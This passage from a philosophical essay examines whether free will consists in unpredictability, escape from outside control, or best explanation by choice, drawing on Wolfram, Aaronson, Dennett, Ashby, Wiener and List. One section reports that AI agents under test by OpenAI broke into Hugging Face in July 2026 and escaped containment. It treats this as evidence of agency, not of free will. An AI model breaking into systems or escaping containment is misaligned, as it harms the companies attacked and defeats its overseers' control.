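A simple deterministic device can also defeat prediction. In an example that Takács adapts from the philosopher Richard Holton, a superintelligent computer has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. It has complete information about the laws of physics and how the device works, and it must record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A circuit detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is always wrong, even though the circuit is deterministic. Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics, uses devices of this kind in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*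 (2019) to argue that a deterministic world need not allow Laplace's demon to exist within it.

That is a real limit on prediction, but it does little to show that something has free will. If defying predictions were enough for free will, the circuit would have it, and nobody thinks that a device so easy to build chooses freely.

The predictor can also avoid the paradox by keeping its prediction secret. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the world it predicts, the system learns of the prediction, and the system acts against it. Someone can correctly predict Jacob's vote, for example, if the letter containing the prediction arrives after the election. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that secrecy is not always enough, because a system that can run the predictor's algorithm can work out the prediction itself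 and then do the opposite. He thinks the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem.

Gijsbers is right about machines powerful enough to do what g does. But Jacob cannot run a perfect simulation of himself before he votes, and even Takács, who sides with Gijsbers, accepts that a prediction about a completely independent agent may be correct. The argument therefore applies only to predictions that people hear or could calculate themselves, and a silent observer may still foresee everything they do. Takács grants that the paradox does little to explain free will, and claims only that it removes an obstacle to it, assuming that a free action is one that no predictor could calculate.

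### Processes without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed a different reason why even a silent observer might struggle to make predictions. Astronomers can use Kepler's laws to predict where a planet will be in a century without working through the days in between. For some other processes, the only way to find the outcome seems to be to run every step. Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible.

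His examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise a cell keeps its colour. Starting from a single black cell, the first eight rows look like this:

```
. . . . . . . #
. . . . . . # #
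. . . . . # # #
. . . . # # . #
. . . # # # # #
. . # # . . . #
. # # # . . # #
# # . # . # # #
```

Anyone can work out the next row with a pencil. But Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any computation that a computer can. A method that answered every question about its distant future would therefore also solve the halting problem, and Turing showed that nothing can. (This doesn't mean that every starting row is difficult. A row of white cells stays white forever.)

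Wolfram suspects that human brains also follow definite laws but carry out an irreducible computation, and that this gives rise to "the apparent freedom of human will". Selmer Bringsjord, whose Lovelace Test also relied on the failure of explanation, replied that a will can appear free without being free. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes him as calling Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong".

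A recent preprint tries to close this gap by proving that autonomy requires unpredictability. Poria Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions. Its internal states must not depend only on what is happening around it at the moment, its actions must come partly from its own internal logic, and it must be able both to sense its environment and to change it. The main argument then runs as follows:

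- An autonomous agent that can pursue arbitrary goals can take on the goal of simulating a universal computer, using its environment as the memory.
- It can therefore run any program, including programs for which nobody can settle in general whether they will halt.
- So at least one question about its future, such as whether it will ever reach a certain state, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.
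- Some of its behaviour is therefore irreducible, because a general shortcut would make the question decidable.

The first step is the weak one, because the definition doesn't guarantee that an agent has enough internal states to simulate a universal computer. A central-heating controller that remembers the last hour's temperatures and follows its own schedule meets all three conditions, but it has only a few dozen states, so it can't simulate a universal computer and a technician can predict it completely. The step depends on the extra assumption that the agent can pursue any goal, which already includes the goal of being a universal computer.

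The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an undecidable question concerns an unlimited future. Running a copy of a deterministic agent for a thousand steps will always show what the agent will do in its next thousand steps. Azadi also denies that artificial intelligence can have genuine agency, however complex it becomes, on the ground that it remains "constrained to algorithmic frameworks". But the proofs represent every agent as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and they would apply to a general-purpose computer at least as well as to an animal, so undecidability cannot be the reason for excluding machines.

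The main objection to all these accounts is that they set the threshold too low. Rule 110 can be stated in two sentences, and by the standard of irreducibility it is as unpredictable as anything can be. Yet nobody would say that a row of coloured cells chooses its next pattern. Wolfram argued that complicated behaviour doesn't require complicated rules, so making the rule longer doesn't help.

Defenders can exclude Rule 110, as they could the hurricane, by also requiring agency. Irreducibility would then matter only for the agents it excludes, and the examples give little support for excluding them. Lloyd's wife could predict his order without simulating his deliberations. If a free choice must be irreducible, Lloyd did not choose his lunch freely, even though he considered the alternatives and got what he wanted.

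### Krumm and Müller on the source of a decision

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller accept Bringsjord's complaint and extend it to Lloyd. They think the difficulty of prediction explains why agents appear free but does not show whether they are. They use a thought experiment about a cook called John to argue that the speed of a prediction is irrelevant.

John can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, researchers scan his apartment and everything in it, including his brain, and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates what will happen. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, an earlier version of the paper, distinguish two outcomes. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the researchers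 can tell John they knew half an hour ago that he would make the omelette. If it finishes after breakfast, they can open the safe and show him that the computer arrived at the omelette using only last night's data. If the first result threatens John's freedom, so does the second, because in both cases the computer has reproduced his decision without him. Lloyd's theorem about computing time only helps us determine which outcome to expect.

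Krumm and Müller think John should ask how the computer did it. If it predicted the omelette by a drastic shortcut that had nothing to do with his thoughts, he has reason to worry that his thoughts played no part in his choice. But if every successful simulation had to include a counterpart of his remembering his wife, then those thoughts were indispensable. If we also identify John with the pattern of thoughts and feelings that his brain carries out, rather than with the matter in his skull, then the safe contained another instance of John, and John was the source of the decision there too. Krumm and Müller say a process has computational sourcehood if reproducing its outputs typically requires copying its steps, however long the copying takes.

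They conjecture that many processes have this property, and they try to state this precisely for a universal machine U, which can imitate any machine T when given a description of T. Roughly, there should be a way φ of reading the successive states of T off the states of U:

> state of T at step t = φ(state of U at some later step τ(t)).

Textbook universal machines work like this because they simulate other machines one step at a time. Showing that every universal machine must work this way is much harder. Some machines do unnecessary work, such as calculating an enormous prime number and then printing nothing. A universal machine could detect these machines and skip the calculation, so the conjecture can't cover all machines.

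The choice of φ raises a further problem. A universal machine could keep nearly all of its simulation encrypted and decrypt only the part it was working on. Its states would still contain those of T, but no simple φ could extract them. But if we allow complicated φ, then φ can do the computation itself. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that only counts steps, and a suitable φ can produce the states of any T from that count by running T. By that standard, a clock would be simulating John. They now suspect that φ must preserve structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U, but they have not found a satisfactory definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains open.

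Even if they proved it, sourcehood would not rescue the view that free will requires unpredictability. The computer in the safe could predict John perfectly, and he would still be the source of his choice of breakfast. Sourcehood depends on what the prediction has to contain and doesn't require the prediction to fail. The threshold also remains low, because they expect a large variety of computational processes to have sourcehood and give no reason to exclude cellular automata. This is a smaller problem for them than for Wolfram, because they claim to have formalised only one aspect of what they call free agency, and they intentionally leave out deliberation and blame.

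### Aaronson and uncertainty without probabilities

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, sets a much higher bar. Like the LessWrong post on agency, he does not count unpredictability with known odds, such as that of a radioactive atom. A system has what he calls Knightian freedom only if no external observer can reliably assign probabilities to its behaviour. The observer may use any method that the laws of physics allow, as long as it does not destroy the system. (Aaronson admits that the last condition is vague. A predictor that first replaced every neuron with a microchip would make its job easier, but it's not obvious that the same person would be there afterwards.)

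A digital computer fails this test, even with a random-number generator attached. Anyone can save its complete state and run it again, as engineers can with an AI model, and state the odds of the generator's outputs. Rule 110, the defiant lamp and Lloyd's operating system all fail too, so the proposal avoids the objection that the threshold is too low.

Brains might be different because of the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on the exact quantum state of something in their brain, a predictor may be unable to get the data it needs without disturbing what it measures. The physicist Niels Bohr made a similar point in 1932, remarking that anyone who tried to trace the part played by single atoms in an animal's organs would doubtless kill the animal. But the theorem alone yields only uncertainty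 with known odds. Aaronson therefore also speculates that some quantum states, which he calls freebits, date back to the initial conditions of the universe, that nobody can know even the probabilities for them, and that chaotic processes amplify them until they affect what people do.

He says that he remains sceptical of this proposal, but claims that it is not obviously crazier than the alternatives and that evidence could refute it. The proposal would be wrong if outsiders could predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator. He also rejects the idea that the brain is a quantum computer in any interesting sense.

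The weather is a difficult case for Aaronson. He wants to exclude it because forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated probabilities despite atmospheric chaos. But whether they can depends on how detailed the forecasts must be, and if chaos can amplify freebits in a brain, it could presumably do so in a storm. His safer answer is that Knightian unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient for free will, so a storm could be unpredictable in this sense without being free.

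Aaronson defends the claim that unpredictability is necessary by distinguishing two kinds of compatibilist. Both accept that Alice can have free will in a universe governed by mathematical laws. Strong compatibilists think she could have it even if somebody built a machine that predicted all her choices, or gave exact odds for them, and let her check the predictions afterwards. Weak compatibilists, including Aaronson, don't necessarily accept that she could have free will if such a machine existed. He asks why, if a machine could actually predict everything Alice does, we shouldn't admit that we fully understand why she acts as she does.

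A machine that simulated Alice atom by atom could predict her choices for the coming week without its owners understanding why she makes them. If they did come to understand her, they might find that she weighs reasons and acts on them, which would not show that she lacks free will. Aaronson knows that many people would call Alice free as long as she herself chose what the machine predicted, and List also denies that free will requires unpredictability. Aaronson says he would settle for the weaker claim that unpredictability has something to do with free will, as optics has something to do with the colours we see.

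The old objection about randomness applies to freebits as well. If a quantum state left over from the early universe tips Alice towards tea, the choice isn't any more hers just because nobody could have given odds on it. Aaronson responds that free will combines two ideas, that choices are free of external constraint and that they are "willed by you". He leaves out the second because he thinks science cannot test it, since a sceptic could always say that God or an impersonating demon was the real decider. That is a reasonable way to limit a research programme, but it leaves out the part of free will that would distinguish Alice's choice of tea from an unpredictable twitch.

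## The view that free will begins where outside control ends

A puppet is unfree because someone else moves it. The audience may not know how the strings work or what the puppet will do next, and some may think it is alive, but none of this gives the puppet any freedom. Knowledge of the mechanism isn't what makes it unfree, since a museum curator may understand the puppet as well as the puppeteer does without ever moving it.

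The view that free will begins where outside control ends treats a puppet as the typical case of something unfree. With "control" as X in the schema, a system counts as free when outside parties can't make it do what they want. This fits how people usually complain about losing their freedom, which is about blackmailers and overbearing bosses, and seldom about someone who merely predicted what they would do. Lloyd's wife, for example, foresaw that he would order the chile rellenos without making him order them.

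### Dennett on strings and secrets

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. He calls this ability autonomy and thinks it depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism, because causing something is different from controlling it. A drone pilot controls the drone by correcting its course throughout the flight, whereas someone who throws a stone causes its flight but can do nothing about a gust of wind after letting go. The distant past is more like the thrower, because it gets no feedback on our actions and can't correct them.

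This view should reassure anyone who fears that determinism turns us into puppets, but it does not refute the Consequence Argument, which concludes that if determinism is true, our acts are not up to us, whether or not anyone controls us.

The writer Sam Harris mocked compatibilism with the line "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett thinks the line is correct. Someone who loves their strings will protect them from people who would like to pull them, and this requires some privacy of thought. A poker player whose face shows when she is bluffing gives her opponents some control over her, because they can get her to throw her money away. She has good reason to hide her intentions from the people at the table, but a silent demon in another galaxy that foresaw every card she played would do her no harm. Dennett suspects that people have inflated this sensible wish for privacy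 into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will does not require. This plausibly explains the strict view about prediction. Being predictable is dangerous when the predictor also has a motive and a way to act on the prediction.

Dennett explains the difficulty of controlling something with the engineers' term "degrees of freedom", which means roughly the number of different ways in which a thing can vary. A robot arm on an assembly line has as many as its joints allow. Engineers can reduce the number by clamping a joint, and the operator has to manage the joints that still move. Dennett returned to the theme in a February 2020 lecture in Chicago, which Tufts University's *Publications* page lists as "Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation". Cats are proverbially hard to herd because each can go its own way, and a herder can't attend to all of them at once.

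A system with many degrees of freedom is harder for others to control, but it also has more to control itself. A toddler on ice, for example, can move in many ways but has little control over any of them.

### How much control a controller can have

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), found a way to measure control. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), uses four terms. A disturbance is anything that could push a result away from what somebody wants. A regulator is whatever picks responses to counter the disturbances, and an outcome is what results from a disturbance and a response together. Variety is the number of different possibilities, which Ashby often expressed as a logarithm to base 2, in bits. The law puts a floor under the variety of outcomes:

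> number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

or, in bits,

> log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses).

Suppose that a dial has twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, and that somebody may turn it to any of them. The regulator sees where the dial has stopped and can turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 places. Its best plan is this:

| The dial stops at | The regulator turns it back by | The dial ends at |
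|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 or 9 | 0 | 0, 3, 6 or 9 |
| 1, 4, 7 or 10 | 1 | 0, 3, 6 or 9 |
| 2, 5, 8 or 11 | 2 | 0, 3, 6 or 9 |

The regulator has reduced twelve possible positions to four. In bits, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 ≈ 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. No plan with three responses could leave fewer, because the regulator must use at least one response for four or more of the twelve disturbances, and turning four different positions back by the same amount leaves four different positions. A regulator that could turn the dial back by anything from 0 to 11 places could always return it to 0.

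The result assumes that any single response leads to different outcomes when the disturbances differ. If the regulator could reset the dial to 0 from any position, one response would deal with all twelve disturbances and the law would not apply. An off switch works this way, because it stops a chess program whatever position the game has reached. Stopping a system therefore requires far less variety than steering it, so a person can have complete control over whether a machine runs and almost none over what it does while running.

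The regulator also needs information about what it is responding to. If it can detect only whether the dial has stopped at an odd or an even number, the best it can do is turn the odd numbers back by one, which leaves six outcomes. If it detects nothing, all twelve remain. The forum post *Autonomy freedom and control* argues more generally that the power to control a system depends on the controller's available actions and its understanding of the system. That understanding can be quite selective. In the post's example, a thermostat doesn't need information about how many chairs are in the room.

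When the law is applied to free will, the regulator can be a jailer or an employer, and the disturbances are the agent's possible actions. A jailer with three responses can at best reduce an agent's twelve options to four outcomes, and one with six can reduce them to two. Control thus comes in degrees and depends on the controller. A horse that bolts with a beginner may be docile under an experienced rider, so if freedom consisted in escaping control, the horse would be free relative to the beginner but not the experienced rider. The control view is therefore as observer-relative as the view that free will begins where understanding ends, even though control requires action as well as knowledge.

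Real agents don't have a list of twelve options, either. How much control anyone has depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Parents can usually make a child go to bed, but they can't make the child sleep. Ashby's law states what is needed to narrow the outcomes by a given amount, but it doesn't specify how many must remain before we call the agent free.

The law applies equally to self-control, where the agent is the regulator and disturbances include bad weather and its own appetites. An agent with more possible responses can keep more of its life as it wants it. The same variety of responses that makes people hard for others to control also lets them manage their own affairs, if they use it for that.

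### Wiener's deadline and Samuel's reply

The regulator in the dial example had all the time it needed, but Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, worried about controllers that react too slowly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that we may be able in principle to comprehend the behaviour of any machine we can make. But we might not comprehend it until long after the machine had finished its task, perhaps not for generations, when criticism of what it did would be useless. Similarly, a driver with the skill and the brakes to stop a car may still hit a wall before she can react.

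Wiener compared two medical conditions to show how this happens. A paralysed patient can't move their muscles, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position. The maker of a fast machine can be like the second patient, with a working off switch but no way of knowing that it is time to use it. Wiener also gave the example of a factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible, whose owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

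Understanding and control are more closely connected in Wiener's cases than in the comet example. Astronomers understand the comet but can't steer it, so understanding is not enough for control. In Wiener's cases the means of control exist, but they are useful only if somebody understands what is going on soon enough.

Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers and adjusted their strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the programs could beat the people who had written them, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is a demanding standard, and an owner's control over a well-trained dog doesn't meet it either. The programmers still had some control, since they had chosen which features of the game the machine could consider and could presumably turn it off.

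Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that nobody can be completely both. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the Romans who owned them. But such a philosopher had a will before he got the upper hand, while he was still doing as he was told, which suggests that outside control and free will are not simple opposites.

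Arthur Samuel, who had written a learning checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, Samuel wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

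Samuel's last sentence leaves out the compatibilists, who think the human will could be real even if human actions are mechanical. The rest of his reply is about where a machine's intentions come from, whereas Wiener asked whether anyone could intervene in time. They could both be right about the bottle factory, which has no aim except the one its owner gave it and ruins him by pursuing it. If so, a machine can escape control without having a will of its own, and free will can't be the same thing as escaping control.

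Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in is increasingly out of date, according to Chai and Railton (2025) in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They cite AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself and made moves nobody had taught it. They add that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and plans. Samuel could have called those sub-goals subsidiary intentions, but no programmer wrote the rules by which AlphaZero arrived at its strategies.

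### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had failed to control them, but by August investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could explain a good deal about their motive.

As in Wiener's examples, people understood the agents' behaviour too late to prevent it. But they did eventually understand it, so nobody could call the agents free on the ground that their behaviour remained a mystery. A defender of the control view might call them free because they did something that the people in charge did not want.

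If escaping outside control were enough for free will, the agents would have gained it when the containment failed and would lose it as soon as somebody contained them again. But stronger containment changes what agents can reach, and it needn't change how they decide. Things without free will can also escape containment, as water does when it breaks through a dam.

The agents did differ from water. Breaking into a company's systems takes steps directed at a goal, so the incident is good evidence of agency. It is much weaker evidence of free will. For that, we would want to know whether an agent that recognised the break-in as unauthorised could have stopped for that reason. Samuel would also have asked whether the agents' aim came from the people who set the test. The incident establishes failed containment of goal-directed systems, and whether the agents governed themselves in any stronger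 sense remains open. (Who should answer for damage done while nobody was in control is a further problem.)

### The hurricane and the prisoner

The hurricane is a problem for this view too, because nobody can steer it and yet it has no will. Its order isn't a sign of a will, because order can arise without anything in charge. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes a simulation of flocking in which each virtual bird follows roughly three rules: it keeps some distance from its neighbours, doesn't stray too far from them, and matches their speed. The flock holds together and flows around obstacles, although no bird leads it. Wheeler points out that such self-organisation is common in nature, even in chemical reactions, so it can't be sufficient for the kind of autonomy that agents have.

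In *Self-organization and Self-governance*, Jenann Ismael distinguishes two kinds of system. Some coordinate the movements of their parts to serve goals they have formulated themselves. In others, each part acts on its own and a pattern results. Ismael notes that scientists and philosophers increasingly presume that the first kind of coordination is only an appearance that helps us predict behaviour. She argues that no adequate science of complex systems can do without the distinction.

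Chai and Railton define autonomy as the ability to exercise six capacities of an agent more or less independently, without external control or intervention. These capacities are representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and learning. A grain of sand tossed about by a current has none of them. Neither does a hurricane, so it is not autonomous even though it has no controller.

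A prisoner is the opposite case. Guards decide when she eats and where she walks, yet she still decides for herself whether to inform on her cellmate. A defender of the control view can fairly reply that the guards don't control that decision, so she is free to that extent. This reply is consistent with the lesson of Ashby's law that control comes in degrees.

But the warden can also control the prisoner by giving her a reason to do what he wants. If he needs someone to work in the kitchen and knows that she would do almost anything for an extra visit from her daughter, he can offer her one. She weighs the offer for herself and accepts, just as he planned. Wheeler, following Dennett, allows that an outsider can sometimes control a self-controlling agent in this way, by arranging the circumstances to which it responds, without undermining its basic claim to autonomy.

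If the warden instead had a device that moved her arms and legs, he would get his potatoes peeled just the same, but she would be a puppet. To see the difference, suppose that the daughter falls ill and can't come. The prisoner who took the job for the visit may now refuse to work, while the prisoner with the device will go on peeling. The offer works through her judgement, and the device bypasses it. (Manipulation arguments make the case harder by imagining a controller who implants the reasons themselves.)

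People also give up control on purpose. Tennis players spin a racquet to settle who serves first, and people who jump out of the way of a car react too fast to deliberate. Wheeler thinks a sensible autonomous agent would want to do both. Self-control does not require controlling everything that affects one's behaviour, just as a footballer can score from a free kick without controlling the wind.

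### When self-control takes over

The obvious way to repair the control view is to add that losing outside control matters only when the system's self-control takes over. A puppet whose strings are cut just falls down, so it doesn't become free. On the repaired view, the hurricane has no free will because it has no self-control, and the prisoner who accepts the warden's offer keeps her free will because she is still using her self-control.

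A machine can be under nobody's effective control and still have little control of its own. Wheeler recounts how a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but it had no means of emergency braking because the engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Apart from keeping a safety driver on board, the company had handed the driving over to a system that lacked the control it needed, and nobody would say that this made the car freer.

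The repair needs an account of self-control, and Wheeler takes one from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She asks how far the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour have been shaped by its own experience, how far the agent generated them itself instead of receiving them from a designer, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. Each is a matter of degree, so together they place an agent in a three-dimensional space of autonomy. Her earlier report *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) starts from two opposed intuitions. One, typical of classical AI, is that an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does. The other, typical of robotics and artificial life, is that an agent following a preset internal plan is a mere puppet. Boden thought the two could be reconciled, and the second is a useful warning that an agent may lack autonomy even when its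 behaviour is controlled from within.

Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires the ability to form a life-plan of one's own and revise it in light of experience. This would exclude the checkers programs, which revised their strategies but could hardly decide to stop playing checkers. He leaves open what makes a plan the agent's own and whether having one requires consciousness.

None of this supplies a natural cut-off for free will. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) attributes a simple form of autonomy to bacteria and oak trees because they can track what matters to them. If any amount of self-control were enough for free will, they would have it too. Dennett reserves free will for a particularly powerful form of self-control, but this leaves open how powerful it must be.

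The repaired view bases free will mainly on what the agent can do, and no longer treats an outsider's failure to control the agent as the source of freedom. Under Ashby's law, outside control is relative to a controller, so two jailers can differ in how far they can steer the same prisoner. Whether she weighs the warden's offer for herself does not depend on which jailer she has. Outside control can still take away her freedom by displacing her judgement, as the device does, but a lack of outside control doesn't give judgement to an agent that never had it.

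## The view that free will is attributed where choice is the best explanation

On the view that List developed from Dennett's work, we should attribute free will to a system when treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. For example, someone who knows that a friend hates driving in the dark, and that the last train leaves at eleven, can explain why she left a party early by treating her as having weighed staying against leaving. This explanation counts in favour of her having free will, whereas it would count against it if we attributed free will only to behaviour we could not understand. The view still needs an observer, but one who succeeds in explaining the behaviour.

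### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what we know about its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that.

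Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) applies all three stances to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise be off. The rules and the state of every cell are known, so anyone patient enough can predict the grid from the physical stance without error.

Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally, and an eater destroys gliders that run into it. An observer who knows these objects can take the design stance and predict what they will do without tracking individual cells, at the small risk that stray debris will disrupt them. In principle, somebody could build a general-purpose computer out of such objects and have it play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing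 machine containing such a computer would take about 10 trillion cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell.

Most people would see only a haze on that screen. But an observer who realised that it was playing chess could work out White's best move instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly. (In ordinary chess too, Dennett says, the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which is why the game is interesting.)

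This observer knows the Game of Life's only law and can see every cell. In this case, at least, complete knowledge of the mechanism doesn't make it any less useful to treat the pattern as a chess player. Minsky, by contrast, expected people who thoroughly understood a machine to lose the urge to see a will in it.

### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that an alien might be able to predict people from physics alone. Such a being would not need the intentional stance, so beliefs and choices might seem to be only an aid for less capable minds. Dennett replied in his essay "True Believers" that someone who never takes the higher-level view misses something real, according to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, an article in the journal Daímon.

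Suppose a woman wants a taxi. She might phone for one, use an app or wave from the kerb, and the Martian could predict every movement of her hand in each case. But unless it also noticed that these were three ways of getting a taxi, it wouldn't know why such different movements all brought one, or what she would do if her phone were dead.

Dennett counts a pattern like this as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, suppose a picture has 900 dots, in rows of ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, with a few dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer, unless random flips have ruined most of the picture. Dennett remarks that astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but that nobody has become rich by betting on them.

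By this test, observers discover patterns rather than create them, but different observers may discover different patterns. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both make money. Brown may call his pattern more real, but Jones can point out how much work Brown puts into each bet. Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret a third. One may expect her to order steak and the other lobster, yet over the years they are right about equally often. In his view, no deeper fact determines which of them has described her real beliefs. He is therefore a realist about the patterns, but thinks the choice between them depends on practical interests.

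### List's three conditions

List finds Dennett's account a little too dependent on the interpreter. Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict from the intentional stance. For List, the success of such explanations is only an indicator, like the driving licence, of a capacity that the system really has. He also requires more than agency. In his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

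1. It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
3. It has causal control, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List argues that judges need only these conditions to decide whether somebody acted freely, and that they don't ask whether the person could have broken the laws of nature.

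One objection to applying the first condition to language models is that they may only imitate the text of people who have beliefs, and that they give inconsistent answers to different prompts. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that representing the world accurately would help a system predict text, so training might produce states that work like beliefs even if nobody intended it. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found components in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This finding supports the claim that models have beliefs more than the claim that they have goals, since a model could encode such facts without having goals.

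List thinks the second condition comes with the first. To explain why someone voted for one party, a political scientist assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of a goal, and picked one. Without the options there would be no choice to explain. People who ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction also have the alternative of stopping in mind.

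Determinism seems to rule these alternatives out. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Consider a toy agent with four microscopic states, each of which has only one possible successor:

| Microscopic state | State of the agent | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing a drink | Forms the intention to order tea |
| 2 | Choosing a drink | Forms the intention to order coffee |
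| 3 | Intends to order tea | Orders tea |
| 4 | Intends to order coffee | Orders coffee |

Only one thing can happen given the microscopic state, but either intention can follow if we specify only that the agent is choosing a drink. List holds that the second kind of possibility is the one that matters for free will, provided that our best explanation of the system describes it as an agent with a choice.

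This openness doesn't depend on our ignorance of the microscopic state. Somebody who knows that the agent is in state 1 can still truly say that choosing a drink is compatible with either outcome. But a spinning coin is also compatible with heads and tails, so higher-level openness does little by itself to establish free will. In *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, Kokko objects that List has not answered the old complaint that indeterminism doesn't help free will. In the table, nothing about the agent, described as an agent, settles whether it will have tea, which raises the same problem as quantum chance.

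One could add the agent's preferences to its state. If it strongly prefers tea, it chooses tea, and the choice no longer looks like an accident. But then the agent may no longer be able to choose anything else. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. Dennett took this as a free act without alternatives. List says that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. To keep recanting possible, List has to leave Luther's values out of the facts we hold fixed, although they belong to the level of description at which he says possibility should be judged. He can reply that explaining Luther's stand as a choice requires treating recanting as an option that Luther rejected. That is a reason to list recanting among the options, but incompatibilists were asking whether Luther could have recanted given the values he had.

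The third condition is better supported. According to List, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raising her arm if it passes two tests. Without the intention she would not have raised it, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances she would still have raised it. The exact state of her neurons fails the first test, since she would still have raised her arm if her neurons had been in any of many slightly different states. In Dennett's example of such a cause, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by can read it. What the sign leads people to believe predicts the size of the crowd much better than its colour or lettering does.

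List does not include consciousness among the conditions for free will. He thinks a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. He also separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

### How much better the explanation has to be

A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest, so it seems to have goals, options and control. A thermostat might "believe" that the room is too cold and "choose" to turn on the heating. To exclude both, List sets a threshold. We should attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent is clearly superior, as an explanation, to not doing so. We can explain the thermostat as a switch, and the chess computer as a rule that takes each position to the next, so neither qualifies. (List admits in a note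 that if the rule has to mention the computer's scoring function, we may not have got rid of the choice after all.)

On this view, humans qualify as having free will because an explanation of their behaviour often has to refer to choice. List says an AI system also qualifies if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible".

Whether a mechanical explanation is feasible depends on who is attempting it. A user at home can't explain a language model mechanically. Its developers can explain some of it, as OpenAI's staff explained the goblins, and better tools may let them explain more. If feasibility set the threshold, a model could have free will for its users but not for its developers. The view was supposed to rest on the success of explanation by choice, but it would then depend on the failure of mechanical explanation, and so again on the observer's limited resources.

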